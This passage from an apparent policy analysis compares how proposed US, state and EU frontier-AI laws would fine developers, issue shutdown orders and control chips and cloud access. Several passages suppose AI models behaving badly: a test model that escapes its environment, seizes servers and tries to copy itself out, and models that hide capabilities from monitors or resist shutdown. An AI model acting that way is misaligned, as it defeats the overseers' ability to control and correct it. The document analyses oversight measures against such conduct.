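Private verifiers would face no fine under the July text. It forbids them from knowingly making material misrepresentations, but the fines in that section apply only to developers. A dishonest verifier could lose its licence, and prosecutors might charge it under the general law against lying to the federal government. Congress could easily add a fine as a penalty between licence loss and prosecution.

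The Kill Switch Act has the largest daily fines but narrow coverage. It covers a system only if the system used more than $100 million of computing at market prices and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The incident must also occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) therefore questions whether the bill would reach an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which began during an internal test and involved an unreleased model. If it would not, Homeland Security could not have issued OpenAI an emergency order, and OpenAI could not have been fined for defying one.

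### How the state fines shrank

An earlier version of SB 53 had a maximum fine of $10 million. According to the California Legislature's analysis, lawmakers cut it to $1 million to meet opponents' concerns, and also dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment later cut New York's maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, which brought them closer to California's.

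At the signing ceremony for SB 315, Illinois Attorney General Kwame Raoul seemed to have doubts about the size of the law's penalties. Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* reports that he conceded "one could argue that $3 million is not enough" and called the law a beginning.

SB 53 limits the fine to $1 million whether a developer publishes a report two days late or releases a dangerous model in breach of its own framework. A low limit is defensible for paperwork, since few people would want a company to owe $10 million for a late report. The law could have kept the original $10 million limit for dangerous releases that breach a developer's framework and used the lower limit for the rest.

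Dropping the audits also made the remaining fine less effective, because a developer has less to fear when nobody is likely to discover the breach.

### When a fine deters a developer

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic reasoning in 1968. A fine deters a company that cares only about profit when

p × F > G

Here p is the probability that the company will have to pay, F is the size of the fine, and G is what the company gains from the breach.

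Suppose a developer has revenue of $65 billion a year, or about $178 million a day, and can release a model 30 days early by breaking a safety rule. No public figures show what a month's lead is worth, so assume the early release raises revenue by 10% during those 30 days. The developer would gain about $17.8 million a day, or $534 million in total.

| Fine | Total for 30 days | Probability of punishment needed to deter |
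|---|---|---|
| $1 million a day | $30 million | Does not deter, even at 100% |
| $10 million a day | $300 million | Does not deter, even at 100% |
| $20 million a day | $600 million | More than 89% |
| 3% of annual turnover | $1.95 billion | More than 27% |

The fines compared in the table punish different breaches. The $10 million and $20 million rates are for companies that defy emergency orders. A developer that released a model early, without the report the FRONTIER Act requires, would face the $1 million rate. Under SB 53, it might owe $1 million in total, which this developer earns in about eight minutes.

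Revenue overstates the developer's gain because the developer has to pay for the computing that serves its customers. If it keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar of revenue, it gains $214 million from the early release. A fine of $10 million a day would deter the early release if the probability of punishment were above 71%, but the $1 million fine would still be too small to deter it.

Probabilities as high as 71% or 89% are hard to achieve because officials have to discover the breach, which depends on inspectors and auditors, then decide to act and win the case. If the chances of those three steps are 50%, 50% and 80%, the developer has a 20% chance of paying. To outweigh a gain of $534 million, the fine would have to exceed $2.67 billion, which is more than the EU could impose on this company.

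The calculation leaves out some consequences of being caught. Customers may leave, investors may sue, and a licensing authority could take the licence away. Many managers also obey the law because it is the law. These are good reasons to expect more compliance than the calculation predicts, but they are weakest when a company believes a rival is about to overtake it.

### Counting violations

Daily fines can grow quickly if a developer commits several violations at once. In the example, fines of $1 million per violation per day would exceed the $534 million gain if the developer committed at least 18 separate violations, each lasting all 30 days. A developer that ignored its whole framework might reach that number if a judge treated each broken promise as a separate violation.

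The FRONTIER Act counts each day of a continuing violation separately. SB 53's penalty section has no such provision. If a developer disregarded its framework for 30 days, its lawyers would argue for one violation and $1 million, and the state might argue for 30 violations and $30 million. New York's law has the same problem, and a judge there would also have to decide whether the second day was a "subsequent" violation, subject to the $3 million limit.

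How violations are counted can matter more than the maximum penalty for each one. California's unfair competition law allows only $2,500 per violation, but a company that misleads many people can commit many violations. In 2022 a state appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 for each violation, and there were more than 240,000. An AI developer with millions of users could owe more under this older law than under SB 53.

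### Setting the amount

A legislature could avoid guessing how large a fine must be to deter by tying the maximum to the developer's gain from the breach. If a judge could fine a developer up to five times that gain, the maximum fine would deter whenever the probability of punishment was above 20%. The government would have to prove the gain, which is difficult when nobody knows how many customers would have signed up without the breach. A share of turnover is a cruder measure, but officials can find it in the company's accounts.

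A turnover limit also works poorly for a developer with large investments and few sales. The developer's total spending on AI development might be a better basis. The FRONTIER Act already uses that spending, together with revenue, to sort companies into tiers.

Large fines give a developer more reason to hide its mistakes. Suppose a developer discovers a breach that carries a $30 million fine and thinks officials have a 20% chance of finding out. If it keeps quiet, its expected fine is $6 million. A developer that cares only about money will report itself only if the reduced fine is below $6 million, so officials would have to offer a discount of more than 80%.

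The Kill Switch Act would require Homeland Security to consider whether the company disclosed the violation voluntarily, how serious the violation was, how much the company was to blame, its past violations and its efforts to comply. The FRONTIER Act has no such list. Judges could consider the same factors, but a developer deciding whether to disclose a violation would not know how much credit it would get.

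### Graduated enforcement

Ian Ayres, an American law professor, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, proposed a way to combine leniency with severe penalties in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They reasoned that some companies want to comply but make mistakes, while others calculate what they can get away with. A regulator that punishes everyone harshly turns the first group against it, and one that only persuades lets the second group break the rules.

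They recommend that the regulator normally start with persuasion and move to harsher measures only if the company does not cooperate. They draw this as a pyramid, because the regulator should use the mild measures at the bottom often and the severe ones at the top rarely. A company listens to a friendly warning partly because it knows that harsher measures could follow.

Suppose a safety standard requires a developer to search its AI agents' logs every week for unauthorised access, and an inspector finds that it has missed three weeks. Under graduated enforcement, the response might go as follows:

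1. The inspector explains the rule and asks for the missing searches.
2. If the developer does not carry them out, the regulator sends a formal warning with a deadline.
3. If the deadline passes, the regulator orders the developer to install automatic searches by a fixed date.
4. If the developer ignores the order, it pays a daily fine that increases each month.
5. If it still refuses, the regulator suspends its licence, and prosecutors consider charges against the managers responsible.

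Current laws contain only parts of this. New York and Illinois will have a higher limit on penalties for repeat violations. Under the Kill Switch Act, a minor violation or technical defect would not count if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovery. In the EU, the AI Office can hold a structured dialogue before formally requesting information. The Commission can then evaluate the model, request specific measures and impose a fine.

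Graduated enforcement depends on a regulator having time to escalate. If a developer leaves a model's weights on an unprotected server, a warning letter is the wrong response, because a theft would be irreversible. Ayres and Braithwaite treated starting gently as a presumption, which allows exceptions. An AI law could list these in advance, for instance theft of weights, false statements to officials, and release of a model that failed a required test.

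The approach also needs penalties that officials are willing to use. If the regulator can choose only between issuing a warning and shutting down a model that hospitals rely on, developers may assume it will only ever issue warnings. Fines and orders to correct specific faults give the regulator credible options in between.

### Corrective orders

A corrective order specifies what fault a company must fix and by when. It is especially useful when a standard is vague. OpenAI defended its release of GPT-5.3-Codex by arguing that the wording of its own framework was ambiguous. If an official had then ordered the company to apply the disputed safeguards by a set date, it could have challenged the order but would have struggled to claim that it did not know what to do.

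Under the U.S. House of Representatives' July text of the FRONTIER Act, a developer that misses the 14-day deadline for answering its verifier's recommendations risks a fine of up to $1 million a day. But none of the provisions that carry a fine expressly requires the developer to carry out the recommendations. It could avoid the fine for lateness by replying on time that it intended to do very little. The under secretary's rules could make some corrections compulsory, but these fines apply to breaches of listed provisions of the act, and the list does not mention those rules.

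Representative Trahan's November revisions add corrective orders, which could fill this gap. When she publishes the bill text, it will need to specify who can issue an order, how serious a fault must be to justify one, and what penalty a developer faces for ignoring it.

The main drawback of corrective orders is that a company may wait for one before following the rules. If officials fine a developer only after it disobeys an order, a profit-seeking developer will break any rule that costs money to follow. The regulator should therefore be able to fine a company for an obvious or deliberate breach. If a company broke a rule because the wording was unclear, an order alone is fairer.

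The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, already relies heavily on orders. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice unless the company broke a specific rule, but it can seek penalties from a company that violates an earlier order. Facebook accepted an order about users' privacy in 2012. The FTC later accused it of breaking that order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue.

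The Facebook case shows that a fine for breaking an order can be large, but the fine came seven years after the order. A frontier developer could release dozens of models in that time.

### Criminal penalties and personal liability

A company's shareholders ultimately pay its fines. The executive who decided to break the rule may have received a bonus for releasing a model early and changed jobs before the company is fined. Criminal penalties are meant to punish that executive directly, and the executive cannot pass a prison sentence on to shareholders.

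The FRONTIER Act would make it a crime to wilfully violate an emergency order, or to wilfully direct, induce or procure a violation. An executive who told staff to keep a suspended model running for an important customer could therefore go to prison for up to ten years. An engineer who misread the order and left one server on should be safe from conviction, because prosecutors would have to prove that the violation was wilful.

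The bill's maximum criminal fine is $1 million per violation, a tenth of the civil fine for a single day. But a general federal law lets a court fine a convicted defendant up to twice the gain from the crime, unless calculating the gain would complicate sentencing too much, and nothing in the bill excludes that law. If defying an order brought in $534 million, the figure from the earlier example, the fine could reach about $1.07 billion.

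The bill's criminal penalties apply only once officials have issued an emergency order. An executive who hid an alarming test result, and so kept officials from learning enough to issue an order, would not commit a crime under the bill. Other laws might apply if the company had lied to officials or destroyed evidence they were seeking. The Senate bill of 2024 went somewhat further by making it a crime to knowingly release a model that officials had prohibited. The Kill Switch Act contains no criminal penalty.

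Prosecutors often find it hard to prove what an executive knew, since a decision in a large company may pass through many people. After two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing agreed in 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, to settle a criminal charge. Prosecutors charged only one person, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the aircraft, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

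Legislators have tried two ways around the problem. One is to stop requiring prosecutors to prove that the defendant knew about the violation. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president after inspectors found rodents in one of the company's food warehouses. He had the authority to prevent the violation and failed to do so, and he was fined $250. Such a rule is tolerable when penalties are small, but imprisoning people for failures they did not know about would be harsh, and the risk of prison might deter capable people from running an AI company's safety team.

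Regulators can also require executives to sign their company's reports. Since 2002, the chief executives and chief financial officers of companies listed in the United States have had to certify their financial reports, and they can go to prison for up to 20 years if they wilfully certify a false one. Signing makes it harder for executives to claim ignorance later, and gives them a reason to ask questions before they sign.

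The FRONTIER Act requires the lead auditor to sign the compliance audit and the verifier's lead partner to certify that an assessment is accurate and complete, but it requires nothing comparable from the developer's chief executive. Congress could require the chief executive to certify each year that the company has followed its framework and disclosed every known breach to its auditor. The criminal penalty for false certification should cover only deliberate lies, so that an executive who signs in good faith and later discovers a mistake has no reason to hide it.

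### The enforcement record

No developer appears to have paid a fine for breaking a frontier-safety law by early December 2026. There had been few opportunities to impose one, because SB 53 and the EU's AI Act were the only laws in the table in force, and the Commission had gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models only four months earlier. It does not appear to have announced any such fines. Its first formal step would normally be a request for information, which need not become public.

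California has taken the most visible action by suing OpenAI under laws older than SB 53. The state is seeking civil penalties and changes to the company's conduct. If it wins under its unfair competition law, the total penalty will depend on how the judge counts violations, each of which carries a penalty of up to $2,500.

A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. Even if the agency finds that a company misled the public, the first result would most likely be an order, with penalties only if the company violated it.

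The attorneys general of New York and Illinois will be able to enforce their states' laws from 1 January 2027. Illinois's compulsory audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins, so until then its attorney general will have to rely on incident reports, whistleblowers and the developers' own documents to learn of broken promises.

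## Suspending a licence or stopping a model

A developer can pay a fine and leave a dangerous model running. To stop the model, an authority needs power over the developer's licence or over the model itself. The authority can use either power alone. It might bar the developer from training new models while customers keep using the old ones, or switch off one model and leave the developer's licence intact.

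### From refusal to shutdown

When an authority refuses a licence, the model stays off the market and nobody loses a service they already rely on. The authority can also let the developer go ahead under conditions, such as keeping the model away from the open internet. Suspension withdraws a licence temporarily, usually until the company fixes a fault. Revocation ends the licence, and the company has to apply again to get it back. A halt order stops a model that is already running, whether or not the developer needed a licence for it.

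Aviation regulators often ground an aircraft model without suspending the manufacturer's licence. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after its second crash, and lifted the order 20 months later. During the grounding, Boeing kept its certificate to build aircraft, and airlines continued to fly Boeing's other models.

The Administrative Procedure Act already limits how American agencies take licences away. An agency must normally give the holder written notice of the breach and a chance to comply, unless the breach was wilful or public health or safety requires faster action. A company that applies in time to renew a licence for a continuing activity also keeps the old licence until the agency decides. An AI authority therefore could not stop a developer by letting its licence expire while a renewal application was pending.

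### The FRONTIER Act's emergency order

The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary stop or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Act would not license developers, so officials would have no developer's licence to suspend. The Secretary's power would cover every frontier developer, including those too small to need an auditor. The Secretary would have to consult the under secretary for AI security but would not need that official's agreement.

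1. **Warning.** The Secretary tells the developer about the danger and gives it a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the danger is too close for that, the Secretary can skip this step but must explain why in writing.
2. **Provisional order.** The Secretary needs only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The order lasts up to 45 days.
3. **Hearing.** The developer can demand one, and the Secretary must then justify the order with evidence.
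4. **Final order.** The Secretary sets out the facts and reasons in writing. If the department has published methods for judging such risks, it must apply them first. The order lasts 90 days.
5. **Renewal.** The Secretary can renew the order for up to 90 days at a time, as often as necessary, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that point.
6. **Lifting the order.** Every order must state what would end it. The developer can apply to have it lifted, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer.

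If the developer received a provisional order on 1 March, the order could become final on 10 April, after a hearing. It would then lapse on 9 July unless the Secretary renewed it. The developer could ask a court to review the order only once it was final.

The bill also bars the Secretary from issuing a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different. If the Secretary rules on the hearing early, the provisional order ends seven days after the ruling. For a ruling on 20 March, the final order has to be ready by 27 March.

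The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. Read literally, this lets the Secretary act against any model that poses such a risk today, even if the disaster might be years away. A developer would argue that "imminent" has to mean the disaster is close. Congress should choose between these readings, because the first gives the Secretary something close to a general power to take unsafe models off the market, while the second gives only an emergency power.

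The rule on published methods also gives a department a reason to delay publishing them. Once it has published methods, it must complete a technical assessment before it issues a final order, but until then it can make the finding without one. A deadline for publishing the methods would remove this incentive.

### Three other designs

Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 would let only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., suspend a model, and the Commerce Department would have to ask it to do so, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the department would need a court order even if its own staff had already decided that the danger was imminent.

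This protects a developer from an official who wants to punish it, which Anthropic has reason to worry about after the export controls of June. It can still be quick, since federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours. But Commerce would have to gather its evidence before it could stop a model, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let it stop the model and gather the rest of the evidence afterwards. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

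The list of dangers is also shorter, covering biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, but not chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Baker Botts notes that Anthropic's underlying framework covers only companies that train very large models and have annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual research budget above $1 billion.

ARI would let officials act first but make them go to court quickly. A senior official in an office named in the statute could halt a model at once, or recall one from service. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government had asked a court to extend it. If it had, the order would stay in force while the court considered it, up to a fixed time limit. To uphold the order, the court would need "substantial evidence" of present or imminent severe harm.

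ARI expects officials to use the emergency order rarely, because every developer's framework would have to state when the developer must stop. If the developer and the regulator disagreed about whether a safeguard was good enough, the developer would have to wait until they settled the dispute. That rule may matter more than the emergency order, because a developer that has to wait has a strong reason to produce its evidence quickly.

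Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would act first. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text grants a narrower power, which could be used only after an incident. If officials discovered that a well-behaved model could help amateurs grow a virus, they could not use this power until an incident occurred.

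The U.S. House of Representatives' text sets a low threshold for an order once something has gone wrong. A model meets it if it conceals a capability from a monitoring system, resists an instruction to shut down, or pursues a goal its developer did not intend, even if nobody is hurt. The developer has 48 hours to ask Homeland Security to reconsider. The department has five days to answer, and the request counts as refused if it does not. The developer also has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

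| Proposal | Who acts first | Trigger | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Present or impending catastrophic risk | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a listed danger | No limit reported |
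| ARI's blueprint | Senior official named in the statute | Present or imminent severe harm | 72 hours, unless the government goes to court |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | A listed incident that has already happened | No expiry date |

The FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act could conflict if both passed. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through that Act's procedure, unless another law expressly refers to it. The Kill Switch Act contains no such reference. A developer under a Homeland Security order could therefore argue that only the Commerce Secretary had the power to issue it.

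The Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November. Broadband Breakfast reported that Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wants it passed before this Congress ends. 80,000 Hours sees signs that kill-switch legislation might win enough bipartisan support to override a veto. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* mentions a separate draft bill on catastrophic risks by Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz.

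### A model that escapes during a test

On 1 June, a large developer is testing a model it has not released. The model breaks out of its sealed test environment, takes over some of the company's other servers and tries to copy itself to an outside computer. Engineers disconnect it. Nobody has been hurt, but it is unclear whether a copy got out, and the managers want to restart the model the next day to finish the test.

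The FRONTIER Act could apply to this model, because the emergency power covers development and internal use. The Secretary would have to link the escape to a disaster large enough to meet the bill's definition. That seems possible, since a model that can take over one company's servers might do the same to an electricity company's. The bigger problem is that the developer has 72 hours to report a loss of control, so Commerce might not hear of the escape until 4 June, two days after the restart.

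ARI's emergency order could also apply to the model, on a similar timetable. An official who halted the model on 4 June would have until 7 June to ask a court for an extension. The blueprint does not define "severe harm", so much would depend on how Congress defined it.

Anthropic's draft lists models that evade their developer's control, so the escape is the kind of event it covers. The draft bars other officials from suspending a model's "development, deployment, or internal use", which suggests that the judge could suspend all three. But Commerce would first have to persuade the judge that the escape threatened deaths or damage on the required scale. Until then, the managers would decide whether to restart the model.

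The Kill Switch Act would probably not cover an incident in which an unreleased model broke out of a structured test, because the bill excludes structured testing. Homeland Security could argue that the test ended when the model broke out. The bill's revenue minimum is a bigger obstacle, because an unreleased model has brought in no revenue. Homeland Security could change that minimum by regulation, but it could not change the bill's definition of an incident.

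None of the four would stop a copy that had already left the developer's control. An order can require the developer to stop running the model, but a copy on someone else's server has no operator who will obey. Somebody would have to find the server and persuade its owner to switch it off.

### Restriction, withdrawal and recall in the EU

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict the availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it. Restriction might limit the model to certain customers, while withdrawal stops further supply. Recall also takes the model away from people who already have it, which for a hosted model means disabling it.

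The Commission would normally start by requesting information and perhaps evaluating the model. It can then hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The Act sets no maximum duration for a restriction or recall.

Although the Act calls these measures requests, the Commission can fine a provider that ignores them. The fine is capped, so a provider that expected to earn more than the cap from the model could be tempted to ignore the request and pay. Under the FRONTIER Act, the US attorney general could also get an injunction, and a company that defied it would be in contempt of court.

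National authorities have a similar power over high-risk systems such as recruitment software. They can order a provider to correct, withdraw or recall a system, and can give it at most 15 working days to comply.

It is uncertain whether the Commission could have stopped the model that escaped on 1 June. The AI Act generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. The Commission does expect developers to manage systemic risks from the start of training, but it would have a stronger legal case for stopping the model if the developer had already released it in Europe.

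### Whether anyone would believe the threat

A shutdown power deters a developer only if the developer thinks officials would use it. It is doubtful they would when hospitals use the developer's models to write patient records and electric utilities use them to find security flaws, because a shutdown would disrupt this work. The developer can reasonably expect officials to settle for a warning.

Take a breach that carries a 1% chance of a $500 billion catastrophe, or an expected loss of $5 billion. If shutting down all of the developer's models for 30 days costs its customers $400 million a day, the total is $12 billion, and an official who compares the two sums will not do it. If the official stops only the newest model and customers fall back on the previous one, the cost might be $20 million a day, or $600 million in total. The threat to stop one model is then much more believable than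 the threat to stop them all. (These figures are hypothetical.)

Revoking a licence is harder still when few companies can take over the work. In 2002 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen lost the right to audit listed companies after a criminal conviction, and it collapsed, leaving four large auditors. Three years later KPMG, one of the four, admitted to a tax-shelter fraud. Prosecutors let it pay $456 million and avoid a trial, and many observers thought the prosecutors were afraid of losing another auditor. An AI authority overseeing perhaps six large frontier developers would face the same choice.

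The US government has shown that it will cut off a supplier it relies on. Raul (2026), who signed a brief supporting Anthropic, says in *Trump’s Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law* that the administration had used the company's technology for missions in Venezuela and Iran. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using it after a dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance. By 1 May, the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

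That episode is only weak evidence about a safety shutdown. The government was choosing its own suppliers and could accept the inconvenience itself. A regulator that shut down a model would inconvenience hospitals and firms that had no part in the dispute and might not find another supplier with enough spare computing power.

### Narrower orders and continuity plans

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary restrict a model for particular people, uses or means of access, or until the developer adds a particular safeguard. An order could stop a model from running code on the internet but let doctors keep using it to summarise records. After a panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight in January 2024, the FAA similarly grounded about 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel and let each one fly again once it had passed an inspection.

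A narrow order works only if the developer can carry it out. MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute* recounts that the June export controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled the models for everyone. A licensing authority could make developers show in advance that they can separate customers by country, turn off single capabilities and go back to an earlier model. The Kill Switch Act would partly do this by requiring companies to be able to suspend individual accounts and patterns of use. It would also have Homeland Security consider requiring measures such as slowing a model down or moving its users to a backup.

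Continuity plans for AI could follow the example of banking. Since the 2008 financial crisis, the largest American banks have had to write "living wills" that explain how they could fail without causing other banks to fail. When a smaller bank fails, officials often close it on a Friday and reopen it on the Monday under a new owner. A regulator could similarly require a frontier developer to keep its last approved model ready to run, and require hospitals and utilities to name a second supplier and practise the switch once a year.

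Fallback plans cost money, and a fallback model can have the same fault as the model it replaces. If a developer discovers that its newest model hides its abilities from testers, the previous version may do the same, especially if the developer built one from the other. An authority should therefore examine the fallback just as carefully.

Officials can also stop development without interrupting existing services. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Dario Amodei's November essay, reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A 90-day order against training would last about twice as long. The developer could lose its lead, but hospitals would keep the services they already use, which makes such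 an order one of the more believable threats.

The waiting period Amodei wants Congress to impose would work in this way without an accusation of wrongdoing. Anthropic already waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier in research on its successors, except for safety work. Amodei would have the law set the period at 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency extend it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that the whole plan fails if the regulator does, and that Amodei doesn't say how to keep its officials honest. This is a fair objection to any open-ended power to extend the period, but limiting the number of extensions, or requiring a judge to approve each one, would address much of it.

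### Published weights and developers abroad

A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers. Once it has published the weights, everyone who downloaded them has a complete copy, and the developer can recall the model only by asking them to delete it. If 10,000 people have downloaded a model and 99% of them comply, 100 people still have copies and can make more.

The FRONTIER Act's orders bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. They don't bind an unconnected person who has already downloaded the weights. The bill treats publishing the weights of a released model as a substantial modification, so the developer must publish a safety report beforehand or at the same time, but it doesn't need approval. A licensing law could require developers to get approval before publishing weights. It could also require them to offer the model through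 their own servers for a few months first, while officials can still stop it.

Theft can also put a model's weights beyond the developer's control. 80,000 Hours considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. A kill switch can't stop a stolen copy, so the security conditions in a licence have to prevent the theft.

A government has some power over foreign developers that want customers in its country. In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the company's app disappeared from the Italian app stores. DeepSeek had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Italians could still download the model's weights, so measures like these can make a foreign model less convenient for ordinary users but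 will barely hinder a determined attacker.

An American developer might also move abroad to escape a licence. Whether this works depends on what the law licenses. A company that moved to the Gulf would still need a release licence to sell its model to Americans, but it might not need a licence for training. It would have to take engineers, investors and a huge number of chips with it, and the chips are the easiest of these for a government to control.

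### Enforcement through cloud providers

Training a frontier model takes so much hardware that it is hard to hide. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and training might use 40% of that. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 2.9 million chip-days, or roughly 32,000 chips running for 90 days. Newer chips lower the number, but the developer still needs a large data centre, and many developers rent one from a cloud company.

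A licensing law could require cloud companies to check for a licence before supplying enough computing to require one, and to cut off a developer whose licence an official had suspended. The FRONTIER Act goes a small way towards this, because a cloud company that knew about an emergency order and helped the developer keep the model running would also be violating the order.

A developer could try to avoid the check by splitting its work among several cloud companies. If the threshold were 10^25 operations per customer, it could rent slightly less than that from each of eleven companies. Training one model across distant data centres is harder, but developers are getting better at it. The cloud companies would therefore have to verify their customers' identities and report to one office that could add up the totals. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed rules to make American cloud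 companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report certain large training runs, but it does not appear to have finalised them.

Governments have only begun to close the loophole that lets developers rent chips abroad. Lau and colleagues report that on 16 November 2026 Commerce issued an interim rule aimed at Chinese developers that used overseas data centres to rent chips they could not legally buy.

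Enforcement through cloud companies has little effect on a developer that owns its data centres. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are both developers and cloud companies, so they would check themselves and, in some cases, decide whether to cut off a competitor. An official should make that decision, and the cloud company should only carry it out.

### Chips that need a licence to run

Chip controls apply to developers that own their hardware. At present, officials enforce them mainly at the point of sale, by deciding who may buy, and chips can be diverted afterwards. American agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, on suspicion of smuggling. According to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department did not put the company on its trade blacklist until 23 November.

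Checking where chips are would help with enforcement. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, concerns such checks, and Nvidia has said it will require some overseas cloud companies to verify the location of its chips. One method is to time a chip's reply to a signal from a trusted computer. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. The check can reveal a smuggled chip but cannot stop it from working.

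A chip with a renewable licence would stop by itself. James Petrie described a simple version in 2024, in a paper on what he calls offline licensing:

1. The regulator creates a digital signature that only it can produce, and the manufacturer builds a way to check that signature into the chip's basic software, or firmware.
2. The regulator signs a licence for one particular chip, covering a fixed amount of use.
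3. The owner loads the licence onto the chip, which does not need an internet connection.
4. The chip counts down as it works. When the licence runs out, it stops or slows down until the owner loads a new one.

Petrie thought manufacturers might be able to add this to some existing chips within a year through a software update, because chips such as the H100 already seem to have the necessary security features. He acknowledged that an attacker with physical access to a chip could defeat the system, though doing so reliably on thousands of chips might be difficult and expensive. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024) also found that much of the technology exists, but that it would need far better protection against governments and other capable attackers.

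No manufacturer appears to sell AI chips that need a regulator's licence to keep running. An earlier attempt to limit what chips could do partly failed. In 2021 Nvidia restricted how well some graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency, then accidentally released software that removed the limit from one of them. Nvidia also opposes kill switches in its chips, arguing that hackers would exploit them. Anyone who stole the regulator's signing key could indeed issue licences to anyone, and a government that lost the key might be unable to renew its own licences.

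Even secure chip licences would work poorly in an emergency. If each licence lasted 30 days and renewals were spread evenly, the average chip could run for another 15 days after officials decided to stop it. Shorter licences would stop a developer sooner but make an accidental outage more likely. A simple licence also covers a chip regardless of which model it is running, so refusing to renew it would stop the developer's safe models as well as the dangerous one. Chip licences are better suited to a developer that has moved abroad or ignored an order for months. They would do little about published weights, because many open models can run on one or two servers, and the world already has millions of chips without the mechanism.

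### Certifying countries

A country can keep chips away from unlicensed developers abroad more easily if other countries do the same. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. The organisation would set minimum standards for regulating civilian AI and check whether each government had adopted and enforced them. National regulators would still license their own developers.

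Member countries would enforce certification through trade restrictions. They would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips and other specialised equipment. Governments that wanted their companies to have access to member countries' markets would have a reason to regulate those companies properly. A developer that moved to an uncertified country would lose customers and could lose access to hardware.

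Trager and colleagues model their proposal partly on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits whether governments enforce them, but it cannot ground an airline. Individual countries impose the penalties. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) judges whether other governments meet ICAO's standards, and it downgraded Mexico's safety rating in May 2021. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until the FAA restored the rating in September 2023. The restriction caused passengers limited harm, so the FAA could keep it in place for more than two years.

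AI would be harder to police at the border than aircraft. A customs officer can see which country an aircraft comes from, but not whether engineers used an unlicensed model to design a car part. Restrictions on chips and hosted AI services would be easier to apply than a ban on everything made with AI. The proposal also leaves out military AI, so a government could keep its certificate while a military laboratory did the most dangerous work.

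The other difficulty is that countries may be unwilling to exclude those that fail an audit. A downgrade works in aviation because most countries need access to American airports. But few countries could do without American or Chinese AI if either country failed an audit. Exporters also lose money when they refuse a sale. Lau and colleagues describe records showing that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then. For certification to work, chip-producing countries would have to refuse sales of that size to any government that failed its audit.
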